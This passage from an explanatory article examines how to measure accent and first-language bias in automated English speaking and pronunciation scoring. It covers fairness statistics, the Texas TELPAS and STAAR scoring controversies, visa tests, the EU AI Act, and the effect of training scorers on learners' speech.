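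This pattern could appear in a fair grader. Dutch speakers' transcripts show more signs of good English, such as a wider vocabulary and fewer mistakes. A classifier trained to identify Dutch speakers can therefore do fairly well by identifying strong candidates. Its "Dutch" direction is then partly a direction for good English, which a grader should be sensitive to.

The same pattern could also appear in a biased grader. BERT may have learned that certain turns of phrase are typical of Dutch speakers and associated with high marks. It would then give extra credit to a weak Dutch speaker who uses them, and none to an equally weak speaker of another language. Both explanations give B below 1. Labroo and colleagues warn that sensitivity to a trait doesn't imply unfairness when the trait correlates with proficiency.

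Another of their experiments offers a hint. They repeated the analysis with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's numbers as a longer list of mostly zeros, which may make different traits easier to separate. In BERT's smaller layer, the value for Dutch moved from 0.52 to 0.92, which indicates almost no influence. The values for the levels of English changed less, from 0.46 to 0.67 for A2, 0.63 to 0.71 for B1, and 0.76 to 0.68 for B2.

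Labroo and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder loses part of the signal, and the weaker value for A2 supports this. But the much larger change for Dutch would also be expected if the original direction had mixed Dutch with good English and the autoencoder had partly separated them. The values after this step also varied more between repeated runs, so they can't show which explanation is right. A better test would compare the grader's scores for Dutch speakers with its scores for other speakers who got the same marks from examiners.

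## How to measure whether a score is biased

A gap in average scores between groups, such as the Dutch speakers' lead in the data of Labroo and colleagues, doesn't prove score bias, because groups of test takers differ in schooling, contact with English and who decides to take the test. To compare people who are equally good at what the test measures, researchers need a separate measure of each person's ability, usually marks from human raters.

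### The machine's share of a gap

Suppose human raters mark two groups of learners on a scale with a standard deviation of 1, and a machine marks the same answers.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Machine | 2.7 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| Machine minus human | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

The machine scores group B 0.8 points higher than group A, but human raters also score group B higher, by 0.5, so only the remaining 0.3 comes from the machine. If the raters are biased against group A's accent, part of the 0.5 is bias too, and comparing the machine's scores with theirs can't reveal it.

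Testing organisations usually express the machine's share as a standardised mean difference (SMD), which is a group's average machine score minus its average human score, divided by the standard deviation of the human scores. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) traces the usual limit of 0.15 for all test takers together to a 2012 paper by Williamson, Xi and Breyer, which also sets a stricter limit of 0.1 for a single group. Group A's SMD is −0.3, three times the single-group limit, and group B's is 0.

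Another version of the SMD first puts the machine and human scores on the same scale by subtracting each set's overall average and dividing by its standard deviation. If the groups are the same size and both standard deviations are 1, group A is 0.25 below average with the human raters and 0.4 below with the machine, while group B is 0.25 above and 0.4 above. The SMDs are −0.15 and +0.15, so both groups fall outside the limit and the machine appears to favour group B. The difference between the two SMDs is 0.3 in both versions, so it is the safer figure to report.

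### Failing without using the L1

Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019), in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, showed that a scorer with no information about anyone's L1 can still break the limit. They worked at Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs TOEFL, and used 26,710 spoken answers to an English test from 4,452 people, with 742 native speakers each of Arabic, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. Human raters had marked the answers from 1 to 4. German speakers averaged 3.35 and Japanese speakers 2.29.

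To see how the measures behave, Loukina and colleagues built artificial scorers. One added random noise to the human mark, then predicted the mark from the noisy value. Its scores correlated with the human marks at 0.83. Its SMD was −0.13 for German speakers and +0.11 for Japanese speakers, both larger in size than the 0.1 limit.

This happens because an imperfect scorer pulls its predictions towards the average. Very good answers get slightly too little and weak ones slightly too much, and German speakers gave many of the very good answers. If a scorer of this kind correlates with the human marks at r, and a group's human average lies d standard deviations above the overall average, then

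SMD ≈ −(1 − r) × d

The German speakers' average was about 0.78 standard deviations above the overall average, which gives −0.17 × 0.78 = −0.13. When Loukina and colleagues drew a subset of answers in which all six groups had the same spread of human marks, the standardized mean differences (SMDs) shrank to below 0.02.

The pull towards the average also affects the worked example. If the machine's score rises by only 0.8 points for each extra point from the human raters, their gap of 0.5 should become 0.4 in the machine's scores. The machine's actual gap is 0.8, so its scores for learners with the same human mark differ by 0.4 points, not 0.3.

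### Accuracy, overall difference and conditional difference

Loukina and colleagues proposed three measures to separate these effects. Each one estimates how much of the variation in the machine's errors L1 explains, where S is the machine's score and H the human mark:

- Overall score accuracy uses (S − H)², and shows whether errors are larger for some groups.
- Overall score difference uses S − H, and shows whether the machine marks some groups higher or lower than the raters do.
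- Conditional score difference also uses S − H, but takes the human mark into account first. It shows whether people with the same human mark get different machine scores.

The measures can disagree widely. Another artificial scorer used only a person's home country and the country where they took the test. It gave each group roughly its average human mark, so its errors nearly cancelled out within each group. As a result, L1 explained 0.2% of the overall difference, but 20.7% on the conditional measure.

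They then tested a real speech scorer whose recogniser was trained on 800 hours of non-native speech by speakers of more than 100 languages. The table compares three versions.

| | Correlation with human marks | Accuracy | Overall difference | Conditional difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 0.71 | 0.2% | 1.7% | 6.2% |
| A separate model for each L1 | 0.72 | 0.3% | not significant | 13.5% |
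| Only features that vary little with L1 | 0.67 | 0.4% | 4.5% | 3.0% |

The version with separate models is the fairest by overall difference but the least fair by conditional difference. A developer could therefore make either the second or the third version look best by choosing which measure to use. Loukina and colleagues don't rank the measures in general, but they consider a large conditional difference unacceptable in a high-stakes international test.

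For German speakers, even the direction of the difference depended on the comparison. With one model for everyone, the machine marked them 0.11 points lower than Spanish speakers, relative to the human marks, but 0.16 points higher among people with the same human mark. Their SMD of +0.08 was within the limit. But by the formula above, a scorer with the same accuracy and no information about L1 would have given them an SMD of about −0.23, so they had an advantage of about 0.3 standard deviations despite the acceptable SMD.

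### Noise in the human marks

The conditional measure also has a weakness, because it relies on noisy human marks. When two raters marked the same answer in this data, their marks correlated at only 0.66, so about a third of the variation in a single mark is noise. If a German speaker and a Japanese speaker both get a 3, the German speaker's rater was probably slightly harsh, because German speakers average more than 3, and the Japanese speaker's rater was probably slightly generous, because Japanese speakers average less.

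A machine that measured speaking ability perfectly would therefore score the German speaker higher. The expected difference is about a third of the 1.06-point gap between the groups' averages, or 0.36 points. Loukina and colleagues measured a conditional difference of 0.49 points between the two groups, so much of it could come from noise in the human marks. The conditional differences for all six groups also follow almost the same order as their human averages, as we would expect if noise contributed to them. The artificial scorers couldn't reveal the problem because Loukina and colleagues built them from the same noisy human marks.

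*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), a study of French writing tests, also suggests that rater agreement matters. It found no bias on any of the three measures in its full sample. Among texts with weak rater agreement, however, candidates' usual language explained up to 20% of the variation in error size.

### Testing single features

Differential feature functioning applies the conditional test to one of the machine's measurements instead of the final score. For example, if Spanish speakers talk faster than Korean speakers who received the same human mark, speech rate functions differently for the two groups.

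Loukina and colleagues used this test to choose the features for the third version in the table. L1 explained from under 0.1% to 11% of the variation in each of their 77 features, with a median of 3.4%. They dropped every feature above 3%, which left 34. The Japanese speakers' SMD improved from −0.26 to −0.18, which is still beyond the limit.

A feature that varies with speakers' first language (L1) isn't necessarily unfair. One group may speak faster but make more grammar mistakes than another, and the two differences may cancel out in the final score. Comparing features across L1 groups is most useful for finding where a known bias enters the score.

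### Matching on the rest of the test

Differential item functioning (DIF) occurs when equally able people from different groups have different chances of doing well on a question. To check for it, researchers usually match people on another measure of ability, such as their results on the rest of the test. Suppose researchers use a reading test to sort two groups of 100 learners into a low and a high band, and everyone then answers a speaking question.

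| | Low band | High band | Average speaking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 learners, average 2.0 | 20 learners, average 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Group B | 20 learners, average 2.2 | 80 learners, average 3.2 | 3.0 |

The groups' average scores differ by 0.8, but by only 0.2 among learners in the same band. Dividing the 0.2 by the standard deviation of the scores gives the size of the differential item functioning (DIF). Testers commonly call DIF weak below 0.17, moderate from 0.17 up to 0.25, and strong from 0.25.

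Kwako, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Does BERT Exacerbate Gender or L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment?*, measured differential item functioning (DIF) in the ELPA21 experiment that Kwako also describes in his dissertation. They sorted pupils into ten bands by their listening, reading and writing, then compared nine L1 groups with Spanish speakers. In grades 9–12, the average size of the DIF in the human marks was 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.170 to 0.222), and BERT added 0.025 (0.011 to 0.039). Almost 90% of the DIF in BERT's scores was therefore already in the human marks, and no single L1 group showed a significant difference between its DIF in the human marks and its DIF in BERT's scores.

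The direction of the differential item functioning (DIF) depended on age. In grades 2–3, speakers of Marshallese and of Mayan languages scored lower than Spanish speakers with the same proficiency. In grades 9–12, nearly every group scored higher than the Spanish speakers. Longer answers also produced more DIF. For the older pupils, DIF was 0.184 higher on the question that needed the longest answer than on the one that needed the shortest.

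Unlike the three measures of Loukina and colleagues, DIF can reveal differences that are already in the human marks. But it assumes that listening, reading and writing predict speaking equally well for every group. If pupils in one group speak English with friends but read little of it, they may speak better than their other results suggest, and the group would then show DIF without any bias. Kwako and colleagues couldn't identify the cause of the DIF they found. It didn't shrink when BERT marked only the transcripts, so accent probably doesn't explain most of it, though BERT learned from the marks of raters who had heard the accents.

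### Error rates and flags

When researchers measure bias in transcripts, the result can depend on which group they use for comparison. In *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025) tested a small version of Whisper on five groups of people speaking Dutch to a computer: native children, native teenagers, older native adults, non-native teenagers and non-native adults. After they trained the model further on speech by native Dutch adults, the average word error rate of the five groups fell from about 56% to 49%.

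The gap in error rate between the five groups and native adults in telephone conversations rose from 1.6 to 25.9 percentage points, because the native adults' error rate fell much further. But the gap between the best group and the other four shrank from 18.9 to 13.7 points. The training therefore increased bias by the first measure and reduced it by the second.

For apps that flag individual phones, a simple measure is the predicted positive rate, the share of each group's phones that the system flags. *Beyond Native Norms* (2026) reports this rate for a detector trained on Librispeech and then adapted with human error annotations from L2-ARCTIC. The detector flagged 23% of Vietnamese speakers' phones and 12% of Arabic speakers' phones, the largest gap between any two L1s.

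The gap could come from bias or from Vietnamese speakers making more mistakes. The study's other figures help distinguish the two. Of every 100 phones from Vietnamese speakers, the system flagged 23, and 73% of the flags were right, so it found about 17 errors. Those were 70% of all errors, so there were about 24 errors in total. The other 6 flags were on the 76 correct phones, a false rejection rate of about 8%. The table repeats this calculation for each L1.

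| | Phones flagged | Phones marked wrong by annotators | Correct phones flagged | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 23% | 24% | 8% | 30% |
| Hindi | 16% | 11% | 12% | 47% |
| Mandarin | 15% | 12% | 10% | 49% |
| Korean | 14% | 13% | 9% | 49% |
| Spanish | 14% | 12% | 8% | 46% |
| Arabic | 12% | 10% | 8% | 52% |

Vietnamese and Arabic speakers had the same false rejection rate. Most of the gap between their flag rates came from errors annotators had marked, and the system also caught a larger share of the Vietnamese speakers' errors. The system flagged the most correct phones for Hindi speakers, although their flag rate was closer to the Arabic speakers' than to the Vietnamese speakers'. To equalize the flag rates, a developer would have to flag more correct phones for Arabic speakers or miss more errors for Vietnamese speakers.

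Even these differences may not be caused by L1. The L2-ARCTIC test set in *A Full Text-Dependent End to End Mispronunciation Detection and Diagnosis* (2021), which other studies also use, has six speakers, one for each L1. The Vietnamese speaker is a man and the Arabic speaker a woman, according to *Improved Mispronunciation detection system using a hybrid CTC-ATT based approach* (2022). *Beyond Native Norms* divides the speakers as earlier work did, so its gap of 0.11 may be a difference between two people.

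### Small groups

*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* reports a correlation of 0.40 between its speech-timing score and human fluency marks for its 20 Taiwanese speakers, one of its two largest L1 groups. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.16 to 0.85, so the scorer could be useless for this group or very good. The four groups of four speakers gave no stable estimate. The study therefore draws no conclusion about whether the score is fair.

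A correlation within a group also can't detect the kind of bias in the worked example. If a machine took 0.3 points off every Taiwanese speaker's score, the correlation would stay the same.

Small groups make SMDs unreliable too. The next table is for an unbiased scorer whose scores correlate with human marks at 0.75. The difference between a person's standardised machine and human scores then has a standard deviation of about 0.7.

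| Speakers in the group | 95% margin of error of the SMD | Chance of breaking the 0.1 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | ±0.69 | 78% |
| 20 | ±0.31 | 53% |
| 100 | ±0.14 | 16% |
| 200 | ±0.10 | 5% |

With 20 speakers per group, the limit would flag this fair scorer more than half the time. Real biases of 0.2 or 0.3 would also be hard to tell from chance.

Looking for the largest gap makes this worse. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that common summaries of the differences between groups are too high on average. Chance spreads the groups' results further apart than they really are:

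expected variance between groups = true variance + average sampling variance

With six groups of 20 speakers, the unbiased scorer in the table would show an average gap of about 0.40 between the highest and lowest SMD. The gap would still be about 0.13 with 188 speakers per group, as in the test set of Loukina and colleagues. Small groups also inflate the average size of DIF. With groups as small as those of Kwako and colleagues, it would be about 0.05 even if there were no DIF, though their 0.196 is far higher.

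Researchers often estimate the margin of error by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from their data and repeating the calculation on each. Lum and colleagues found that this doesn't remove the noise already in the data, and that the resampling adds more. They propose subtracting both kinds of noise from the variance in performance between groups. On a real income dataset, the usual measures showed statistically significant differences in a model's performance between groups, but the corrected measure did not.

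### What a sound audit needs

ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) recommends documenting which groups the auditors will compare, which analyses they will run and how many people each group needs. Doing this before anyone sees the results makes it harder to pick a flattering measure afterwards. For the 0.1 limit, the table above suggests about 200 speakers per group. If a language has few test takers, auditors can oversample them and correct for this in the overall results.

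Auditors also need to test the system on answers it wasn't trained on. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) criticises an earlier study of essays for testing a model's fairness on the same corpus, questions and four L1 groups used to train it. Some combinations of L1 and level contained only four essays.

At least some answers need scores from two independent raters. Casabianca and colleagues show that dividing the correlation between machine and human scores by the square root of the correlation between the two raters estimates how well the machine would match an average over many raters. For the first scorer in the comparison by Loukina and colleagues, this gives 0.71/√0.66, or 0.87. The second set of human scores also helps auditors estimate how much of a conditional difference could be noise.

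Auditors should report the average human and machine scores, the SMD and the conditional difference for each group, all with margins of error. They can check the human marks for DIF by using an independent measure of ability, such as another section of the test. For single phones, they should report false rejections and false acceptances separately. They should check total scores as well as single answers, since an error that looks small on one answer may add up over a whole test.

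When a question exceeds a limit for a group, someone still has to review the question and the answers. ETS describes a test in which two questions exceeded the 0.1 limit for a racial or ethnic group. Staff kept the question with an SMD of 0.12 because the group was small and a review found no fairness problem. They stopped using the one with an SMD of 0.145 because its wording was potentially troublesome, the group was large, and the effect on many of its members' reported scores was substantial. The first group's small size was a weak reason to accept the 0.12, since the true difference could have been larger as easily as smaller.

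## What biased scores do to learners and test takers

A biased score can mean a letter marked red in an app, another year of remedial classes or a refused visa. Scoring a whole test produces the same two errors as detecting mispronounced phones. A false rejection fails someone whose English is good enough, and a false acceptance passes someone whose English isn't. The two errors harm different people, and the amount of harm depends on how the score is used.

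### Wrong feedback in practice apps

In a practice app, false rejections mostly waste the time of learners whose accents listeners accept but the acoustic model rejects. These learners may spend an evening trying to fix a sound that was fine. By the rates in the previous section, annotators had accepted roughly two in three of the phones that the detector tuned on L2-ARCTIC flagged for the Hindi speaker, and about one in four of those it flagged for the Vietnamese speaker. These figures are rough because there was only one speaker per language. A user whose flags are mostly wrong will either stop trusting the app or start changing good pronunciation.

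False acceptances harm learners whose mistakes the model scores as correct. A learner who says "soo" for "zoo" and sees a green letter has no reason to practise Z. She can't complain about the error because she doesn't know about it, and she may only find out when a listener is confused. She can usually undo both harms by asking a teacher, though that is harder if she bought the app because she had no teacher.

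### Placement and exit in schools

Schools use English tests to decide which pupils get language support and when it ends. A false rejection keeps a fluent pupil in support classes, which can crowd out electives and advanced courses. A false acceptance takes support away from a pupil who still needs it and who must then follow subjects like chemistry in a language she only partly understands. Schools and parents tend to challenge scores that look too low, so officials learn a lot about false rejections from complaints but almost nothing about false acceptances.

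Texas has the best-documented case. Federal law requires the state to test its English learners every year, and about a million pupils take the Texas English Language Proficiency Assessment System (TELPAS), which covers listening, speaking, reading and writing. Each part has four levels, from beginner to advanced high. Until 2018, teachers rated speaking from one-to-one conversations or from what they had heard in class. Since then, pupils in grade 2 and above have spoken their answers to prompts into a microphone, and software has scored most of the recordings.

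The Texas Tribune's *After six years of low scores for students learning English* (2024) reports that about half of pupils in grades 4–12 reached the top level in speaking in the four years before the change, but only about 10% have done so each year since 2018. Adding up the grade tables in the Texas Education Agency's *Frequency Distribution of Scale Scores* (2025) shows that 6.7% of pupils in grades 4–12 reached the top level in speaking, compared with 28% in listening, which pupils also take on a computer but which needs no speech scoring.

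Pupils don't need to pass TELPAS to graduate, but a low score can keep them in the programme. Until 2024 they had to reach the top level in all four parts to leave. Now they can leave with the top level in three parts and the next level down in the fourth, so a low speaking score does less damage than it used to. Educators told The Texas Tribune that pupils who stay in the programme can miss electives, and that teachers may hesitate to recommend them for the advanced courses that colleges look for. TELPAS results also make up 3% of the state's ratings of schools and districts.

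### Did the machine cause the fall?

The agency replied that scores often shift when a state starts evaluating everyone in a standardised way, and that speaking and writing are harder than listening and reading. It also said that humans train and monitor the scoring system, that a technical advisory council approved it, and that the system sends answers it can't handle to a person. The Texas Education Agency's *Technical Digest 2020–2021* goes further, stating that results from 2018 on can't be directly compared with those from 2017 and earlier, because the state completely redesigned the speaking test and set new cut scores that summer.

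The objection is fair, because the test, the standards and the scorer all changed at once, and it's impossible to tell from the drop alone which change caused it. The older figures are also questionable, since teachers rated their own pupils and the state had last audited their speaking ratings in 2011. The true share of fully fluent speakers before 2018 may have been well below half.

A later change to the writing part helps separate these explanations. In 2021, teachers rated collections of pupils' classwork. By 2024, pupils wrote their answers in an online test, and software did most of the scoring from grade 4 up. The table shows the average level, from 1 (beginner) to 4 (advanced high), using the Texas Education Agency's 2021 digest and its *Technical Digest 2023–2024*.

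| | Writing 2021 (teachers) | Writing 2024 (online test) | Speaking 2021 | Speaking 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 3 | 2.46 | 1.93 | 2.27 | 2.15 |
| Grade 5 | 2.98 | 2.47 | 2.46 | 2.42 |
| Grade 8 | 3.13 | 2.24 | 2.19 | 2.26 |
| Grade 12 | 3.20 | 2.47 | 2.29 | 2.20 |

Writing scores fell in every grade from 2 to 12, by between a third of a level and nearly a whole level, while scores for speaking, where the assessment had already changed, barely moved. Scoring writing involves no speech recognition, and in grades 2 and 3 people scored all of it, but the averages in those grades still fell by 0.34 and 0.53 of a level. So replacing a teacher's judgement with a standardised test can lower scores a lot without speech recognition or automated scoring. Much of the 2018 drop in speaking probably has the same cause. The comparison can't rule out an additional accent effect, because any such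 effect would have been in the speaking scores since 2018.

Talking to a computer may also put pupils off. They get 45 seconds for simple prompts and 90 for harder ones, and can record each answer twice. Among pupils at the lowest speaking level in 2024, the median recording lasted 0.0 seconds in every grade band, so at least half of their answers were silent or nearly so. In 2025 about 24% of pupils in grades 9–12 got the lowest speaking score. Some may have arrived in the country weeks earlier, and others may have been embarrassed or may not have cared about a test that doesn't count towards graduation. Accent can't affect the score of a silent recording, so accent bias is more likely to matter for pupils with middling or high speaking scores.

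According to state figures, top-level pupils typically spoke for 18 to 32 seconds on the short questions and 53 to 59 on the long ones. These figures don't support the Texas Tribune's report that pupils have to fill 45 to 90 seconds to reach the top level.

### What Texas shows about accent

Edith Treviño, a consultant who used to work at one of the state's regional education centres, told The Texas Tribune that she worries the system penalises fluent children who have an accent, mix in words from their first language or don't use academic vocabulary. The last two penalties are at least partly deliberate. The Texas Education Agency's *TELPAS Speaking Scoring Guide* (2025) calls for academic vocabulary at the top score and mentions words from another language in its description of the second-lowest score, so a human marker following it would also take points off for both.

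The guide's standard for accent is intelligibility, meaning whether pronunciation errors interfere with understanding. One of its sample answers with full marks comes from a pupil who is audibly not a native speaker. But the guide also mentions cases in which "a student's accent might have affected scoring", without saying whether it should have. The hand-picked sample shows what the state intends, but it is little evidence of how the software scores thousands of similar speakers.

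Even a small accent penalty could keep a pupil out of the top level. In grades 6–8, the Texas Education Agency's *Raw Score Conversion Table* (2025) requires 32 of 36 points for the advanced high level. A pupil with 31 points gets a scale score of 1599, one short of the 1600 needed. If the software took one point off each of four long answers because of a pupil's vowels, a pupil who deserved 36 would still reach the top level with 32, but one who deserved 35 would drop to 31 and miss it.

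To check its software, the state had people score the recordings of about 5,000 pupils in each of four grade bands in 2021, and their totals correlated with the software's at between 0.83 and 0.89. These are strong results for the test as a whole, but the agency reports them only by grade band, so a penalty for speakers with a particular accent could go unnoticed. Silent recordings probably raise the correlation, since software and people can easily agree that silence deserves the minimum score. The correlation was highest in grades 9–12, where many pupils get the lowest score.

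Rescoring shows individual mistakes more directly. When schools challenge a speaking score, people rescore the recording. Scores rose for 13% of the speaking tests reviewed in 2022 and 9% in 2023. In the Spring Branch district, which submitted more than 800 tests in 2022, scores rose for over a third of submissions that year and about half the next. Software had given the first score in more than 95% of the cases that improved, although humans had checked between 17% and 23% of the state's speaking and writing tests in those years. This suggests that machine scores were more likely than human scores to be too low.

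Schools challenge less than 1% of scores, though, and pay $50 for every review that doesn't raise the score, so they have a reason to send only the scores most likely to be wrong. The 9% and 13% are therefore probably higher than the rate for all pupils. It's also unclear why the first scores were wrong. The software could have misheard a child because of an accent, a quiet voice or a noisy classroom, and the figures The Texas Tribune obtained aren't split by home language or strength of accent.

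Texas could answer the question with data it already collects, by working out the conditional score difference for each home language.

### Since 2024

Complaints about automated scoring in Texas have spread to written answers. In December 2023, the state began using an automated engine to score the open-ended questions on its main school exams, STAAR. Schools requested 2,758 rescorings of reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in spring 2025 and 64,489 in spring 2026, according to *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026). The state raised more than 13,300 scores in 2026, about one for every five requests.

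Computers had graded 58% of the raised scores and people the other 42%. People review only about a quarter of all scores, so human marks were over-represented among the corrections, the reverse of the pattern in speaking. One possible reason is that the engine passes the hardest answers to people. A director at the Texas Center for School Accountability attributed the rise in requests to superintendents telling one another about the process. The agency says that marking essays by hand would take four to five times as many scorers, cost $15–20 million more a year and delay results. These figures show how much the number of known errors depends on how many people request rescoring, though they are not evidence about accents.

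Speaking scores are still hard to challenge. Educators complained in 2024 that they couldn't hear their pupils' recordings and so couldn't tell which scores to challenge. The Texas Education Agency promised easier access to all responses from the 2024–25 school year. Its *How to View Released TELPAS Items* describes an audio player for pupils' answers, but *State Test Reporting Updates 2024-2025*, from ESC Region 13, one of the state's regional service centres for schools, explains that responses are available only for years in which the state releases the test. The state did not release the 2024 test and isn't scheduled to release the 2026 test.

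The Texas Education Agency's *Texas Assessment Program Updates for the 2026–2027 School Year* announces another new version of the test for 2028–29, with five levels instead of the current four. The new levels will again break the series of results. If the state also changes its scoring software that year, nobody will be able to separate the two effects unless the state first has the old and new software score the same recordings.

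### Study, work and residence

Universities and visa programs set minimum test scores, so scoring bias matters most to people near the minimum. Suppose bias against an accent lowers the scores of everyone who has it by five points out of 90, and a visa requires 79. An applicant who deserves 88 still passes with 83, but one who deserves 82 gets 77 and fails. Retaking the test can help someone who had bad luck, but an applicant who failed because of bias will have to pay another fee and will probably lose the same five points again.

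False acceptance at a pass mark helps the candidate at first but does harm later, when a student can't follow lectures or a nurse misunderstands a patient. Where places are limited, it also harms the better speaker who is turned away.

The best-known individual case appears to be a false rejection. In August 2017 *The Guardian* reported that an Irish vet, a native speaker of English with two university degrees, had failed the spoken part of Pearson's PTE Academic, a test that Australia accepts for visas. She scored 74 and needed 79 for permanent residence. Pearson denied any fault in its scoring and pointed out that the immigration authorities had set a high bar.

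The case shows that a native speaker can fall below a pass mark meant for L2 speakers, but not that her Irish accent was the reason. She may have paused too long, spoken too fast for the task or had a poor microphone, and *The Guardian* had no human mark of the same recording to compare with the machine's. A single result also can't show how often this happens. If the score was wrong, though, the error was unusually easy to spot. If a vet from Manila had received the same 74, most people would have assumed that her English needed work, so such errors are probably under-reported for the speakers most exposed to them.

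Test providers differ in how much humans check automated scores. ETS began combining SpeechRater's scores with human ratings for TOEFL's speaking section in 2019. PTE Academic relied on automated scoring from its launch in 2009, and in 2025 Pearson added human review of the content of some open-ended answers. A computer scores the Duolingo English Test, and human proctors mainly look for cheating. For visas, the UK accepts both a version of PTE Academic and IELTS, in which a human examiner conducts and marks the speaking test. Two applicants for the same visa may therefore face different biases, one from automated scoring and the other from an examiner's accent preferences.

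Human review only helps if reviewers see the answers the software gets wrong. A reviewer who judges only content won't correct a low pronunciation score, and if the system passes on only low-confidence answers, reviewers may not see those it misrecognised with high confidence. In *AI can improve test fairness, but human judgement remains vital* (Martin, 2026), Sarah Hughes, who directs Pearson's research on assessment and validity, argues that tests should use AI only where it makes them stronger. Speakers at the same event wanted universities to ask providers how their AI works and to keep people accountable for decisions. Outside the industry, the University of Gothenburg's *Is the use of AI for Language Assessments Reliable Enough?* summarises a 2026 dissertation which found that automated language assessment still has significant shortcomings, especially when the result can decide someone's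 future.

The same problem can arise in hiring, even when employers don't call the assessment a language test. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* describes HireVue, an interview tool that transcribes and scores applicants' recorded answers. HireVue's chief science officer said its assessments judge candidates only on job-related skills, but an applicant can lose points for skills she described clearly if the recogniser gets her keywords wrong. She also gets no pronunciation score, which might have made her suspect the software. Allison Koenecke of Cornell Tech told Axios that using one speech model for everyone looks fair but leads to different outcomes if the model is biased.

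### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that decide admission to education, evaluate learning outcomes or assess job applicants. The list would normally cover an automated speaking exam in a school or university and a tool that scores job interviews. A practice app used at home is a less clear case, because the wording on learning outcomes refers to people in educational and vocational training institutions.

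The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to check their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, to use data that represent the people on whom the system will be used, and to design the system so that people can oversee it. The data requirements are directly relevant to a scorer trained mostly on Librispeech and used on learners. However, a developer could argue that native speech is the right reference for pronunciation, and the Act doesn't settle which accents a fair score should accept.

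These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), they will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses on the Act's list, such as education and hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Until December 2027, a candidate in the EU who suspects that a machine marked her down for her accent has to rely on older discrimination and data protection law, or on the test provider's appeals process.

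## Adding non-native speech to the training data

The EU AI Act calls for representative data, so an obvious remedy for a scorer trained on Librispeech is to add learners' speech to its training set. This works well for speech recognition. Ghorbani and Hansen's network needed only 28 hours of Indian-accented English to recognise Indian speakers about as well as American ones. Pronunciation scoring is harder to fix this way, because the training speech also serves as the standard for judging learners. Learners' recordings contain their mistakes, and a model trained on them may treat those mistakes as normal.

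### The same hours of speech from different speakers

For years, developers added between 10 and 6,591 hours of learners' speech to the training data for scoring systems without measuring what it contributed, mostly assuming that it helped with forced alignment. Shi, Fu and colleagues tested this at ByteDance in *Disentangling the Contribution of Non-native Speech in Automated Pronunciation Assessment* (2023). They used about 1,450 hours of English read aloud by adult Mandarin speakers, for which linguists had transcribed the phones each person actually said.

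Shi and colleagues trained nine acoustic models of the same design on different mixtures of these recordings and Librispeech. They used each model to place the phone boundaries and supply the posteriors for the margin version of GOP, then compared the scores with the experts' marks in speechocean762. Five of the models had 960 hours of training speech, so the amount of data can't explain the differences between those five.

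Some models learned from the linguists' labels and others from dictionary labels, which list the phones the learner should have said. The last column of the table shows how often each model flagged native speakers' phones, compared with the native-only model.

| Training speech | Labels for learners' speech | Correlation with experts' phone marks | Phones aligned within 100 ms | Flags on native speech |
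|---|---|---|---|---|
| 960 h native | – | 0.373 | 82.9% | 1.0× |
| 960 h learners | linguists | 0.512 | 91.1% | 5.7× |
| 960 h learners | dictionary | 0.409 | 87.8% | 6.3× |
| 480 h native, 480 h learners | linguists | 0.477 | 91.0% | 1.2× |
| 480 h native, 480 h learners | dictionary | 0.422 | 88.5% | 6.3× |
| 960 h native, 10 h learners | linguists | 0.425 | 88.4% | 1.0× |
| 960 h native, 10 h learners | dictionary | 0.427 | 87.7% | 1.0× |

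Replacing native speech with learners' speech in the training data raised the phone-level correlation from 0.373 to 0.512. Adding ten hours of learners' speech to the native recordings raised it to 0.425, which is over a third of the full gain from about 1% of the data. A small company could record that much itself. The gain was smaller for whole sentences, where the correlation rose from 0.543 to 0.585. Although all the learners in the training data were adults, the phone-level correlation rose for children too, from 0.319 to 0.424, compared with a rise from 0.407 to 0.559 for adults.

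Training on learners' speech also improved alignment, but a 100-millisecond tolerance is loose, since the average phone in the test recordings lasted 114 milliseconds. Within 25 milliseconds, the native-only model placed 32.7% of phones correctly and the learner-only model 37.6%. To test how much the boundaries mattered, Shi and colleagues combined the native-only model's posteriors with the learner-only model's boundaries. The correlation rose only from 0.373 to 0.382, so nearly all of the improvement came from the posteriors, and the developers' assumption about alignment was mostly wrong, at least for these recordings.

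### What the learner said and what she should have said

Most of the gain depended on the linguists' labels. With dictionary labels, a model trained with 960 hours of learners' speech reached a correlation of only 0.409. Shi and colleagues also trained a model on 960 hours of native speech and 1,430 hours of learners' speech, again with dictionary labels. It reached 0.420, slightly less than the model with ten hours of learners' speech.

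The labels affect how the model scores a mispronunciation. Suppose, with invented figures, that learners read 1,000 words that begin with S and 1,000 that begin with Z, but say S at the start of 300 of the Z words. The training data then contains 1,300 S sounds. The dictionary labels 300 of them as Z, so the model learns that an S sound has a 23% chance of being a Z. When a new learner says "soo" for "zoo", the model gives her Z a posterior of 0.23, whereas a model trained on careful native speech might give it 0.01. With the linguists' labels, all 1,300 sounds count as S, and the posterior for her Z is again close to zero.

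Adding native speech lowers the share of S sounds that have wrong labels. If native speakers read the same words correctly, 300 of the 2,300 S sounds have wrong labels, or 13%. In the ten-hour mixture, which has 96 hours of native speech for every hour from learners, the share is about 0.3%. The measured harm from dictionary labels also shrank as the proportion of native speech grew. They lowered the correlation by 0.103 when all the speech came from learners and by 0.055 in the half-and-half mixture, and made no real difference in the ten-hour mixture.

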